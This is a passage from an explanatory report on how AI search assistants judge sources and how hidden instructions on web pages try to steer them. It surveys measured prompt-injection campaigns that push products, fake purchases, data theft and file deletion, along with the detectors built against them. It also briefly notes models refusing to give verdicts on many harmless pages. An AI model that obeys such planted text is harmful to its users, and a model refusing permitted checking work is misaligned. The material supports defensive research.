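Models can often tell a reliable news site from an unreliable one. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared ratings by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of two organisations that assess news sites, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. They also matched Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of the sites it rates high or low. They did worse on medium-credibility sites, with GPT-4o mini calling 75% of them unreliable and Llama 3.1 calling 66% unreliable. The models also appeared to rate some outlets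 higher or lower than NewsGuard did, depending on the outlets' politics.

But a model that can rate a source when asked may not use that rating when it answers another question. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this in *AuthorityBench* with five fairly small models and 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages, chosen from both prominent and obscure sites. Given all ten pages, the models answered 51% to 58% of the questions correctly, little better than guessing. When each model first rated the sites by their addresses and then answered from only the highest-rated pages, accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%.

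Keeping only the most relevant pages shortened the input just as much but lowered accuracy in four of the five models, so the improvement didn't come simply from having less to read. The models evidently had useful information about the sites that their answers didn't fully reflect. Their ratings of a list of sites generally got worse when the researchers added text from the pages, perhaps because the ratings then depended more on the writing and less on the source.

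Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues made 195 comparisons between the source a model rated more credible and the one it favoured when facts conflicted. In 139, the stated preference pointed the same way and was significantly stronger, but in 38 it was the reverse. Khan and colleagues found that the match between stated and actual preferences varied widely between models and types of source. Wan and colleagues found almost no relationship between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often the model's answer agreed with it.

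### Four assistants and 100 debunked claims

Most of these experiments supplied the passages or tested models outside consumer products. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, instead tested assistants through the websites ordinary users visit. They collected 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, and reworded them to make a search less likely to return the source articles.

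The researchers tested each claim on four assistants, always with web search on: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, ChatGPT with GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who believed it and wanted confirmation. This produced 600 conversations per assistant in the second half of 2025.

Vykopal and colleagues scored the credibility of cited sites using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of about 8,000 domains. They added their own categories, such as government sites and research publications (credible) and known disinformation sites (not credible). They counted social media and other sites with mixed ratings as neither, and left out unrated sites.

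They also measured groundedness, or how far an answer's cited pages support its claims. The model Llama 3.3 70B checked each factual claim against extracts from those pages, then judged the claims separately against only the credible sources and only the non-credible ones.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Claims supported by cited pages | Claims supported by credible pages |
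|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

Non-credible citations were rare, but answers with many citations have more chances to include one. About 14% of conversations with GPT-4o and 15% with GPT-5 contained at least one disinformation source, compared with 3.5% for Perplexity and 4% for Qwen Chat. GPT-4o's share of non-credible citations was also higher for the war in Ukraine (4.6%), a subject on which propaganda outlets have tried to reach AI systems, than for health (1.3%). Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible site, but when it did, such sites supported around 60% of the factual claims in the answer.

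The user's apparent beliefs had little effect on how often the assistants cited non-credible sources. When the user seemed to believe the claim, GPT-4o's share of non-credible citations rose from 1.8% to 2.7% and GPT-5's from 1.9% to 2.2%, while Perplexity's fell slightly. The margins of error overlap for every assistant, so chance could explain these differences.

GPT-5 switched automatically to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its citations were to credible sites, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Reasoning may have helped, but the questions that triggered it may also have differed from the others.

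The test was also easier than judging a new rumour, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim. Fact-checking sites supplied between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations. The scores also don't show whether the assistant told the user that the claim was false.

### Accurate citations of bad pages

An answer can match its source and still be wrong. If an assistant repeats the kettle blogger's invented laboratory tests and links to the blog, the citation is accurate, and a checker that only compares the answer with the page would approve it.

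In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored these two qualities separately for 761,495 citations in ten models' answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They found 30.6% of citations unfaithful, meaning the answer misrepresented the page, and 27.1% unsuitable, meaning the page was the wrong type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. In each group, most citations had only that one fault.

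No model did well on both measures. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were unsuitable, but 42.3% were unfaithful. For Claude Haiku, 30.1% were unsuitable and 12.3% unfaithful. Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off, but ten models from five companies are too few to establish a general rule. They also score suitability by the type of source rather than the individual page, so a doctor's careful blog post could fail while an outdated government page passes.

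GPT-5's 42.3% seems hard to reconcile with Vykopal and colleagues' finding that its cited pages supported 84.5% of its claims. The two studies used different questions and counted different things. If a sentence cites three pages and only one supports it, Vykopal and colleagues count one supported claim, while Seo and colleagues count two unfaithful citations. A user who opens one of the three links has a two-in-three chance of finding no support for the sentence.

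## How many web pages contain instructions for AI readers, and what do they ask for?

Researchers have found instructions like the kettle blogger's hidden line on thousands of real pages, a tiny share of the web. Only a minority of the instructions promote a product, and the most common request is for nonsense, such as a string of random numbers.

### The largest count

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is the part of an address that names the server, such as en.wikipedia.org, and a large website can have several. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, including many ways of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches.

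More than half of these matches were harmless, such as quotations in tutorials. To remove them, the researchers grouped matches with the same wording and position, judged many of the groups from sample pages, and read the unresolved cases one by one. They were left with 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts.

The host rate is a better guide than the page rate to how many site owners add instructions, because an owner can put an instruction on every page at once by adding it to a template. The average affected host had 34 affected pages. On a job board or a marketplace, where many outsiders post under one host, the page rate is more informative.

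The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. This added 3,312 instructions, for a total of 15,387 on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additions can't be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched their phrases. Censys and Shodan also supplied 1,757 of the 2,042 hosts, which changes what a typical host in the total looks like. The two services can find servers that no other website links to, and an assistant's search would seldom reach those.

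Half of the 2,042 hosts have the same instruction, which is to repeat a fixed piece of text endlessly. Almost the same number of hosts use one particular response header, which suggests that the instruction comes from a single product or a widely copied configuration.

### Why the rates are lower bounds

The search could find only the phrases on its list. It would miss most instructions in other languages, instructions inside images, and any that the writer had disguised or worded in an unfamiliar way. It might miss a polite suggestion from the kettle blogger that AI systems mention Brand K first, or a button whose link includes an instruction for an assistant to remember a brand as a trusted source.

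Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media. A site that uses cloaking could show an instruction to AI agents and an ordinary page to Common Crawl's software.

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions try to replace the model's task outright, and they advise developers to look for this pattern first. But they searched largely for phrases of that kind, so they would mostly find such instructions, and subtler ones may also be common.

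The count could instead be too high, because the researchers accepted every match in a response header without reviewing it. They reasonably assumed that such phrases have no ordinary use there. Header matches make up about half of the 15,387.

The chance that a user's question will bring up such a page differs from both rates. In the donated conversation logs, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt. If those were random pages from the archive, roughly one prompt in 2,900 would return a page with an instruction. Search results are far from random, so this estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude. The instructions are rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth, which should lower the risk for assistants that favour well-known sources. Shopping sites and job boards have higher rates even among fairly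 popular sites, so a shopping question may be riskier than one about history.

### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions with similar meanings, and two researchers labelled each group by purpose. An instruction could have several labels, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
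| Protection of content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't copy this text or train a model on it |
| Detection of bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a phrase that reveals an AI wrote the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product or cite this page |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal confidential instructions or passwords |

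The researchers class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. Given the counts in the first two rows, at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must be in both. One instruction asks for random numbers and then sets out terms for any company that trains a model on the site. Its author probably wanted to spoil the data for scrapers, the programs that copy websites in bulk. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that scrapers and other crawlers are the main targets, and that most of the instructions arise from a conflict between website owners and automated data collection. However, an assistant that obeyed one of these instructions would still give its user a useless summary.

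A small, more alarming part of the disruption category consists of 157 instructions, on 24 hosts, that contain computer commands, such as commands to delete files or a database. These commands could do harm only if the model were able to run them and did so.

Instructions meant to detect bots often try to make an AI reveal itself. Some job advertisements tell any AI writing an application to start with a specific phrase, and ask human readers to ignore the request. Another 598 instructions try to expose the model through some other action, such as opening a particular web address.

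The kettle blogger's instruction belongs in the promotion row, which accounts for about 10% of the instructions. This row includes 1,040 attempts to promote content or products, 502 demands for positive reviews, 48 attempts to help a job candidate past AI screening and 542 demands to be cited. All but one of the demands to be cited come from the one website that calls its own pages authoritative, so counting instructions greatly overstates how many websites use this tactic.

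Data theft is the least common purpose, with 13 attempts. Nine are requests for the developer's standing instructions, and the other four are requests for secrets such as access keys.

In the Common Crawl data, website operators wrote 81% of the instructions themselves. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had posted, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in readers' comments and other posts. The comments appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts, so they matter more than that percentage suggests.

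The wording of the instructions is very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 into 363 templates, grouping sentences that differ only in details such as a number or a topic. Just 54 templates cover 95% of the instructions, while 144 appear only once. The most frequent, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. They see the repetition as a sign that the practice is becoming routine, although they found no evidence of coordination. People copying a well-known joke from each other would also produce a similar pattern.

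### Visibility and persistence

About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person reading the page. Most were in headers, comments and other places that browsers never display, and the rest were in ordinary page text hidden by styling. Only 236 were definitely visible. Most of the others, whose visibility was uncertain, had disappeared before the researchers could check them in January 2026.

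Some instructions are invisible to human readers without being deliberately concealed. Response headers, for example, are meant for software, so they are an obvious place to leave a message for a crawler, whether or not the sender has anything to hide. White text on a white background is harder to explain innocently. Excluding cases like response headers, 2,703 instructions, or 18% of the collection, were hidden.

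To see how long instructions last, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an instruction. The figure was 77% at six months and 66% at a year.

These figures overstate how long instructions last, because the researchers started with pages that still had one in October 2025. An instruction that stays up for a year is about twelve times as likely to be in a given snapshot as one that stays up for a month, and one that the owner removed in September would not be in the sample. Most instructions still lasted for months, but about 34% of those in page text in October had gone by January 2026, often because a listing had expired or the owner had changed the page.

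### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl, which contains 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly edition. Google first looked for common injection phrases, then had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results.

Google describes a range of purposes much like the one above and adds one it calls helpful guidance, where site owners ask AI systems to include extra context when they summarise a page. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives the example of a page whose owner wants users to check facts for themselves. Google considers this benign but notes that the same technique could add misinformation. A request like this is hard to distinguish in form from the kettle blogger's, though the two differ in whose interest they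 serve.

The other categories include harmless pranks (such as changing the assistant's tone), search engine optimisation (attempts to have an assistant promote a business) and deterring AI agents. The remaining two, data theft and destruction, are malicious. Most of the deterrents tell AI systems to stay away, but one site tries to lure them to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources.

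Google judged the malicious attempts unsophisticated. It found few data-theft instructions, and one of its examples was plainly a website author's experiment. It found no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. The destructive instructions were simple commands to delete a user's files, and Google thought the example it gave was unlikely to work. Most of the authors seemed to be individuals trying things out or joking.

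Google also repeated the scan on different editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. News reports featured this figure prominently, and Help Net Security called it a sharp uptick. But Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Khodayari and colleagues counted 170 instructions for data theft or computer commands, on at most 34 hosts, which suggests a small base. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the editions. The increase is a good reason to repeat the measurement, but it isn't enough to establish a trend.

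Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers can now use AI agents to automate their work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this type of attack, which is some sign of the interest Google predicts.

### Reports of live campaigns

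Security companies have published individual cases from live websites. The cases show what some attackers want but not how common the attacks are, because the companies chose which cases to publish and don't say how many pages they examined. The companies also sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes one of the clearest attempts at fraud. A page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments, contained 24 injection attempts aimed at getting AI systems that review advertisements to approve the page. Unit 42 called it the first reported case of its kind and knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

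Unit 42 grades its cases by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. This makes some cases sound worse than they probably are. A short comment telling an AI system to delete its database gets the highest grade, "critical", even though it would do nothing to an assistant without access to a database. The advertisement for military glasses is one grade lower, although it is a working scam with a far more elaborate injection.

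In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint on 22 April 2026, Sewani describes ten more cases and calls them all attacks. They include an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, an attempt to obtain a secret key, and a request for donations. Several of the others read more like protests or jokes. One page carries instructions not to discuss its content, on copyright grounds, and to write a poem about corn instead. Another carries instructions to write summaries that credit the author by name, offer his consulting services and repeat the word "cows".

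Sewani takes the exact sum in the PayPal case as evidence of a serious attack, and the reuse of templates across sites as evidence of organised tools. Both inferences are weak, because a prankster can also name a sum and people often copy each other's text. Help Net Security compared the Forcepoint and Google reports and concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

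Better evidence of organisation came that summer. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, which Mascellino (2026) reported on 6 July. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for programming software. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and said they could pay by card or cryptocurrency. The site used search engine optimisation to attract agents looking for help with the software, and showed human programmers the same payment options. Zscaler traced it to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub with ten projects, each linked to a similar website.

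One of those websites, which tried to make agents buy running shoes, had already appeared in Unit 42's March report. Unit 42 presented it as a single case, and Zscaler later tied it to a larger operation. Because the reports overlap, adding up their cases would count some more than once. For example, Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the same $5,000 PayPal demand.

The people behind the second campaign used a copy of the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. They used hidden text to tell AI systems that the copy was the official site and should rank first in answers about DeBank. The kettle blogger used the same method, but the stakes are much higher here because a user who follows the recommendation ends up on a fraudulent financial site.

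Nobody has shown that the first campaign took money from an AI agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but Zscaler found that they were larger than the amount the website asked for and suspects that they came from earlier scams. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the attacker may have set the price low to stay below agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. That is plausible, but a $3 price would also make sense if the attacker wanted human programmers to pay without thinking.

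### Messages for AI that aren't attacks

The scans described so far looked for suspicious phrases. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026), who works for the security company Signals Corps, searched more broadly for any response header written for an AI system. Andrews examined 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition.

Such a header appeared on 7,959 sites. Of these, 7,271 only pointed AI systems to another resource, most often an llms.txt file, which gives language models a guide to the website. On 139 sites, a header recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and Andrews judged 22 of those to be pranks. Website owners who address AI systems in headers therefore hardly ever try to hijack them, at least openly.

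Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in headers on more than 1,600 hosts, compared with Andrews's thirty sites, but most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan, which Andrews did not use. In the Common Crawl data, Khodayari and colleagues found operators' own instructions of any kind, in headers or elsewhere, on only 179 hosts, though they searched more than five times as many pages as Andrews did.

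A week later, on the blog where Andrews published the header study, the company Signals Corps reported that two of the 113,457 sites it had checked had injection attempts in their llms.txt files. That is about 18 sites per million, close to the 11 hosts per million in the October 2025 data, but two cases are too few to support a reliable rate.

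## How are pages with injected instructions detected before the model reads them?

A detector is a program that checks a page before it enters the model's context and either labels it as harmless or flags it as an attack. Its detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless pages that it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, because it could catch every attack by flagging every page.

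The hidden line on the kettle blog is worded like a typical command to an AI system, and a person looking at the page can't see it. Most detectors check for one of these two warning signs and can miss an instruction that lacks it.

### Phrase lists

The simplest detector searches the page for phrases that often appear in injections. It is fast and takes little compute, and engineers can add a phrase as soon as a new attack appears. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Gavish describes using such patterns for urgent fixes because they take effect sooner than a retrained model would. Perplexity's browser agent checks pages against 25 patterns and also uses a classifier based on a language model, according to *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

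A phrase list can't tell an attack from an article about attacks, which is partly why most of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues found were harmless. It also misses new wording and languages it doesn't cover. English phrases may still be useful on sites in other languages. In about a quarter of the attacked pages in BrowseSafe++, the injection is in a different language from the page, most often English. That share could be too high if Perplexity's filters, which supplied most of the pages, are better at recognising English.

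### Comparing the text with the visible page

Some detectors look for text that software can read but a person can't see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) does this for PDFs and web pages. It first selects passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, most of them about reviewing papers or assessing job candidates. It then runs optical character recognition on an image of the area where each passage should appear. If words in the file are missing from the image, the passage is probably hidden.

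This method works however the author hid the text. PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 of Murray's artificial documents, which hid them in various ways, and in 113 real documents. It correctly ignored six documents with visible instructions. It also flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, and all three were false alarms.

Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for common injection phrases, some of which are also on PhantomLint's list, so the perfect score on those documents is less impressive than it looks. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

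PhantomLint is also poorly suited to live search. It averaged 44 seconds per document on the real collection, and an assistant may retrieve dozens of pages for one question. Only 26 of those 119 documents were web pages. PhantomLint's first step could miss the kettle blogger's line because the default phrases don't cover shopping.

A simpler approach is to check the page's styling. Khodayari and colleagues loaded pages in a browser, inspected the element around each instruction, and found 851 instructions in elements no more than one pixel wide or high. This approach needs a separate rule for each hiding method. Altered fonts are especially awkward to handle because they can make the characters on the screen differ from those that software extracts (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026).

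None of these checks would help if the blogger wrote the instruction in ordinary black text.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to recognise attacks from labelled examples. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) created 14,719 sample pages based on text from real websites and added artificial attacks to some of them. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, to pages with and without attacks. Otherwise, a classifier could score well by treating all hidden text as an attack.

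Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, then trained a medium-sized language model, BrowseSafe, on three-quarters of the samples. On the remaining 3,680, it caught 84% of attacks at a setting meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate. Two versions of PromptGuard-2, a much smaller classifier from Meta, caught 21% and 22%. BrowseSafe had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on similar pages, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the models they tested would do as well or better with the same training.

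A classifier's results depend heavily on how closely new attacks resemble its training data. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.91 in the standard test and 0.94 on websites it had not seen, but only 0.86 on new types of attack and 0.79 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page.

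Detectors generally did better on hidden attacks than on attacks written into visible text. The models in the study averaged 85% accuracy on explicit commands and 75% on attacks worded like ordinary business notices. Detection also fell to 76% for multilingual attacks, which The Decoder attributes to many models' reliance on English trigger words.

### Using a model's weakness to detect attacks

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved a different method, known-answer detection. The software asks a separate language model to repeat a random string and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the software flags the text.

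The method works best with a model that is easy to distract, so DataSentinel trains its detector to be unusually vulnerable to injection. The training alternates between searching for injected text that the detector would miss and teaching the detector to fail to repeat the string when it reads that text, while still repeating it when the text is clean.

Liu, Jia and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and nine types of attack. It missed at most 7% of the attacks in any test and flagged at most 1% of clean texts. The original method, without special training, missed up to 21% of the strongest attacks and flagged up to 10% of clean texts.

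Results on attacks against web agents were much worse. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 991 malicious passages from published attacks, including forum posts, pop-ups and image captions. DataSentinel detected 18% of them. Two of the researchers had also worked on DataSentinel, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

Detection rates varied widely around the average. DataSentinel caught 98% of the passages in one group with explicit instructions but none of the malicious posts on Reddit and GitLab. Of the 991 passages, 390 had no explicit instruction, and no detector caught more than 8% of any group of these. For example, if the kettle blogger replaces the hidden command with a false claim about laboratory tests, the model has no instruction to follow and will probably repeat its string.

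### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a page contains an injection. The model needs no special training, and a capable one can recognise an attack by its purpose even if the wording is new. In WAInjectBench, GPT-4o did better than DataSentinel when used this way, but caught only 28% of the malicious passages. GPT-4o's detection rate on a set of malicious posts fell from 70% to 36% when the researchers rewrote the posts to remove the explicit instructions.

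BrowseSafe++ has the best evidence on recent models. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each with an attacked page and the same page without the injection. Most of the injections came from websites that Perplexity's browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injected text but rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy.

The table below shows results for HTML pages in the test set, with detection rates calculated from the study's accuracy and false alarm rates.

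| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

Most of the general-purpose models caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged many harmless pages. The researchers trained a small classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pairs of pages from the same collection. The two pages in each pair differ only in the injection, so the classifier couldn't succeed by learning which topics or layouts are common among attacked pages.

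These detection rates are probably higher than the same models would achieve on all attacks on the web. About a sixth of the pairs reuse artificial attacks from the earlier BrowseSafe collection. The rest come from pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read and that the company's existing classifier or phrase patterns had flagged. Three models, including GPT-5.5, then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and the researchers kept the page only if at least four of the six votes were yes. The test therefore leaves out real attacks that the existing filters missed, and it favours GPT-5.5, which helped choose the pages.

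Detection also depends on the page's format. When the researchers converted the HTML to Markdown, a simpler text format, detection of explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions fell by about 4 percentage points. It fell by 14 to 16 points for three other types of attack, including attempts to override preferences. Those attempts are probably the closest match to the kettle blogger's line. The researchers had checked that the injections were present in every version, so the conversion had not removed them.

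Screenshots can reveal attacks that text detectors miss. In WAInjectBench, the text detectors together caught about 1% of malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o caught 75% from screenshots. But in BrowseSafe++, GPT-5.4 nano did worse on screenshots, with an F1 score of 38 out of 100, compared with 78 on its best text format. A browser agent that uses both text and images may therefore need to check both.

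Using a large model to check pages is expensive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 pages costs $19 to $181 with the frontier models, at list prices, and $0.18 with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier. ChatGPT's searches return about 43 pages per prompt, so checking them all would cost roughly $0.80 to $7.80 with a frontier model and less than one cent with the classifier. A company that runs its own model would pay less than list price, but still much more than it would for the classifier.

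Some models also refuse to give a verdict. In BrowseSafe++, Claude Fable 5.1 refused on 25% to 30% of pages. A developer must either treat a refusal as a flag, which raises the false alarm rate, or let the page through unchecked. Even a correct verdict doesn't guarantee safety if the same model later reads the page, because models sometimes follow injections they can identify.

### Influencing the judge

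A judge is a language model, so a page can contain text meant to influence its verdict. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's security researchers found a program on its platform with thousands of lines of notes, in several languages, written to convince AI reviewers that the code was safe.

The researchers then added similar notes to 100 known malicious or abusive programs and asked seven models to classify them. The test used varying numbers of notes and several languages, for a total of 18,400 requests. Without notes, the models flagged an average of 67% of the programs. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% without notes but only 67% with a moderate number of them. Very large numbers of notes often increased detection instead. With 1,000 notes, another model's detection rate rose to 91%, apparently because it treated the repetition as suspicious.

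Cloudflare emphasises how much of a file the notes take up. Average detection was 53% when notes made up less than 1% of the file and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. But file size may explain much of this difference, because the same notes take up a smaller share of a larger file and the models did worse on large files. They flagged nearly all programs under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. The change in a single model's results on the same programs is better evidence that the notes themselves can mislead a judge.

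The test used program code, so its percentages don't apply directly to web pages. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model sees the code. A web filter could do the same with HTML comments, but it can't remove visible text, such as product reviews, without removing what the user wanted to read.

### Finding the instruction within a page

When a detector flags a page, the software usually discards the whole page, so a user can lose, for example, an entire kettle review because of one injected line. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the injected text so that the software can remove it and keep the rest. Knowing where the injected text is can also help investigators identify which user of a shopping site or forum posted it.

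PromptLocate works in three steps:

1. It splits the text into segments, starting a new one where the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next.
2. It looks for segments with instructions, using a version of DataSentinel. It checks the first segment, then the first two together, and so on, until the detector flags the group. The segment that triggered the flag is marked as injected and set aside, and the search continues until the detector no longer flags the remaining text. A shortcut called binary search avoids checking every group in turn.
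3. It looks for material that belongs to the injection but contains no instruction, such as a text that the attacker wants the model to process. This usually follows the instruction and fits poorly with the rest of the page.

The second step helps because an instruction may be split across several segments. In one test, the detector on its own missed 63% of the injected segments, but PromptLocate still found nearly all of the injected text by checking segments in groups.

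Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate against seven types of attack. The text it identified overlapped almost completely with the real injection, with average scores between 0.94 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing that text also made the attacks much less effective. In simulated banking tasks, for example, the attackers' success rate fell from 65% to zero. The method took about 11 seconds per text on an older graphics processor, but it only has to run on flagged texts.

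PromptLocate can't correct the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses the kettle blog, the search for the hidden line never begins.

### SearchInject

A filter for search results can also consider how a page came to rank highly. An injection has no effect on a search assistant unless the assistant retrieves the page, so an attacker may also use search spam, such as a title stuffed with likely search terms. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combines signs of spam and injection in a single score. Five of the six researchers work at Google, but nothing in the paper indicates that Google Search uses the method.

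SearchInject calculates three values for each page:

- *r*, relevance, is how well the page matches the query according to the search system.
- *a*, abuse, reflects signs of search spam, such as repeated search terms and text that overlaps with other sources.
- *i*, instruction likelihood, is based on words, word pairs and short strings of characters that are common in injections.

It combines them in this formula:

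*s* = σ(*b* + β₁*r* + β₂*a* + β₃*i* + β₄*ar* + β₅*ir*)

The filter multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a risk score *s* between 0 and 1 using the function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The weights, β₁ to β₅, come from training on example pages. The last two terms multiply abuse and instruction likelihood by relevance, so the same signs of spam can count for either more or less on a page that matches the query well.

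The filter removes a page if its score is above about 0.974, which corresponds to a total of about 3.6 before the conversion. The researchers did not calibrate the scores as probabilities, so a score of 0.974 doesn't mean that a page is 97.4% likely to be an attack. They chose the threshold using a separate set of queries, where it caught 80% of the attack pages and removed just under 0.5% of the clean results.

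SearchInject starts with the 100 highest-ranked pages and works down the list until it has accepted ten. If it removes the pages ranked third and seventh, those ranked eleventh and twelfth take the last two places, provided they pass too. The remaining pages stay in the same order.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries. For each query they created four attack pages: one with a stuffed title, one that opened with a summary written for the query, one that copied most of a relevant abstract, and one with search terms in hidden fields. This gave 1,200 cases for each of three ranking methods. With BM25, a standard word-matching method, an attack page reached the top ten in 94% of cases without the filter and 16% with it. For the other two methods, the rate fell from 92% to 15% and from 85% to 14%.

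The filter hardly affected searches without attack pages. For BM25, ranking quality fell from 0.660 to 0.658 on NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. The filter removed 0.59% to 0.65% of clean results in the final test, slightly more than the 0.5% limit used to set the threshold.

Neither main signal did as well alone, as these averages across the three ranking methods show:

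| Filter | Attack pages that reached the top ten | Fall in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of search spam only | 14.4% | 0.111 |
| Instruction likelihood only | 41.7% | 0.007 |
| Combined score | 14.9% | 0.001 |

The spam signals kept out as many attack pages as the combined score but harmed ranking much more, probably because good pages also repeat query words. The instruction signal removed few useful pages but let through many attacks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filters did not use thresholds with the same false alarm rate. The researchers also did not report results for relevance alone, or for a score without the two multiplied terms, so it isn't clear whether those terms help.

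The experiment was much simpler than web search. It used scientific abstracts, which don't have layouts, links, advertisements or publishers' reputations. The filter had seen all four types of attack page during development, although the queries and types of injected request in the final test were new. The attackers did not adapt to the filter. Even so, with one ranking method, half of the attack pages whose instructions resembled ordinary questions about sentiment still reached the top ten.

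A follow-up tested whether the filter also made attacks less successful. SearchInject removed the attack page in 83 of 104 cases where one had reached the top five. But neither of the two small language models tested was confirmed to have obeyed the instructions, even without the filter, so the experiment couldn't show that filtering prevented any successful attacks.

The kettle blog would be a hard case for this filter. It is a real review with no obvious search spam, so its score would depend mainly on one hidden sentence.

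### What companies say they use

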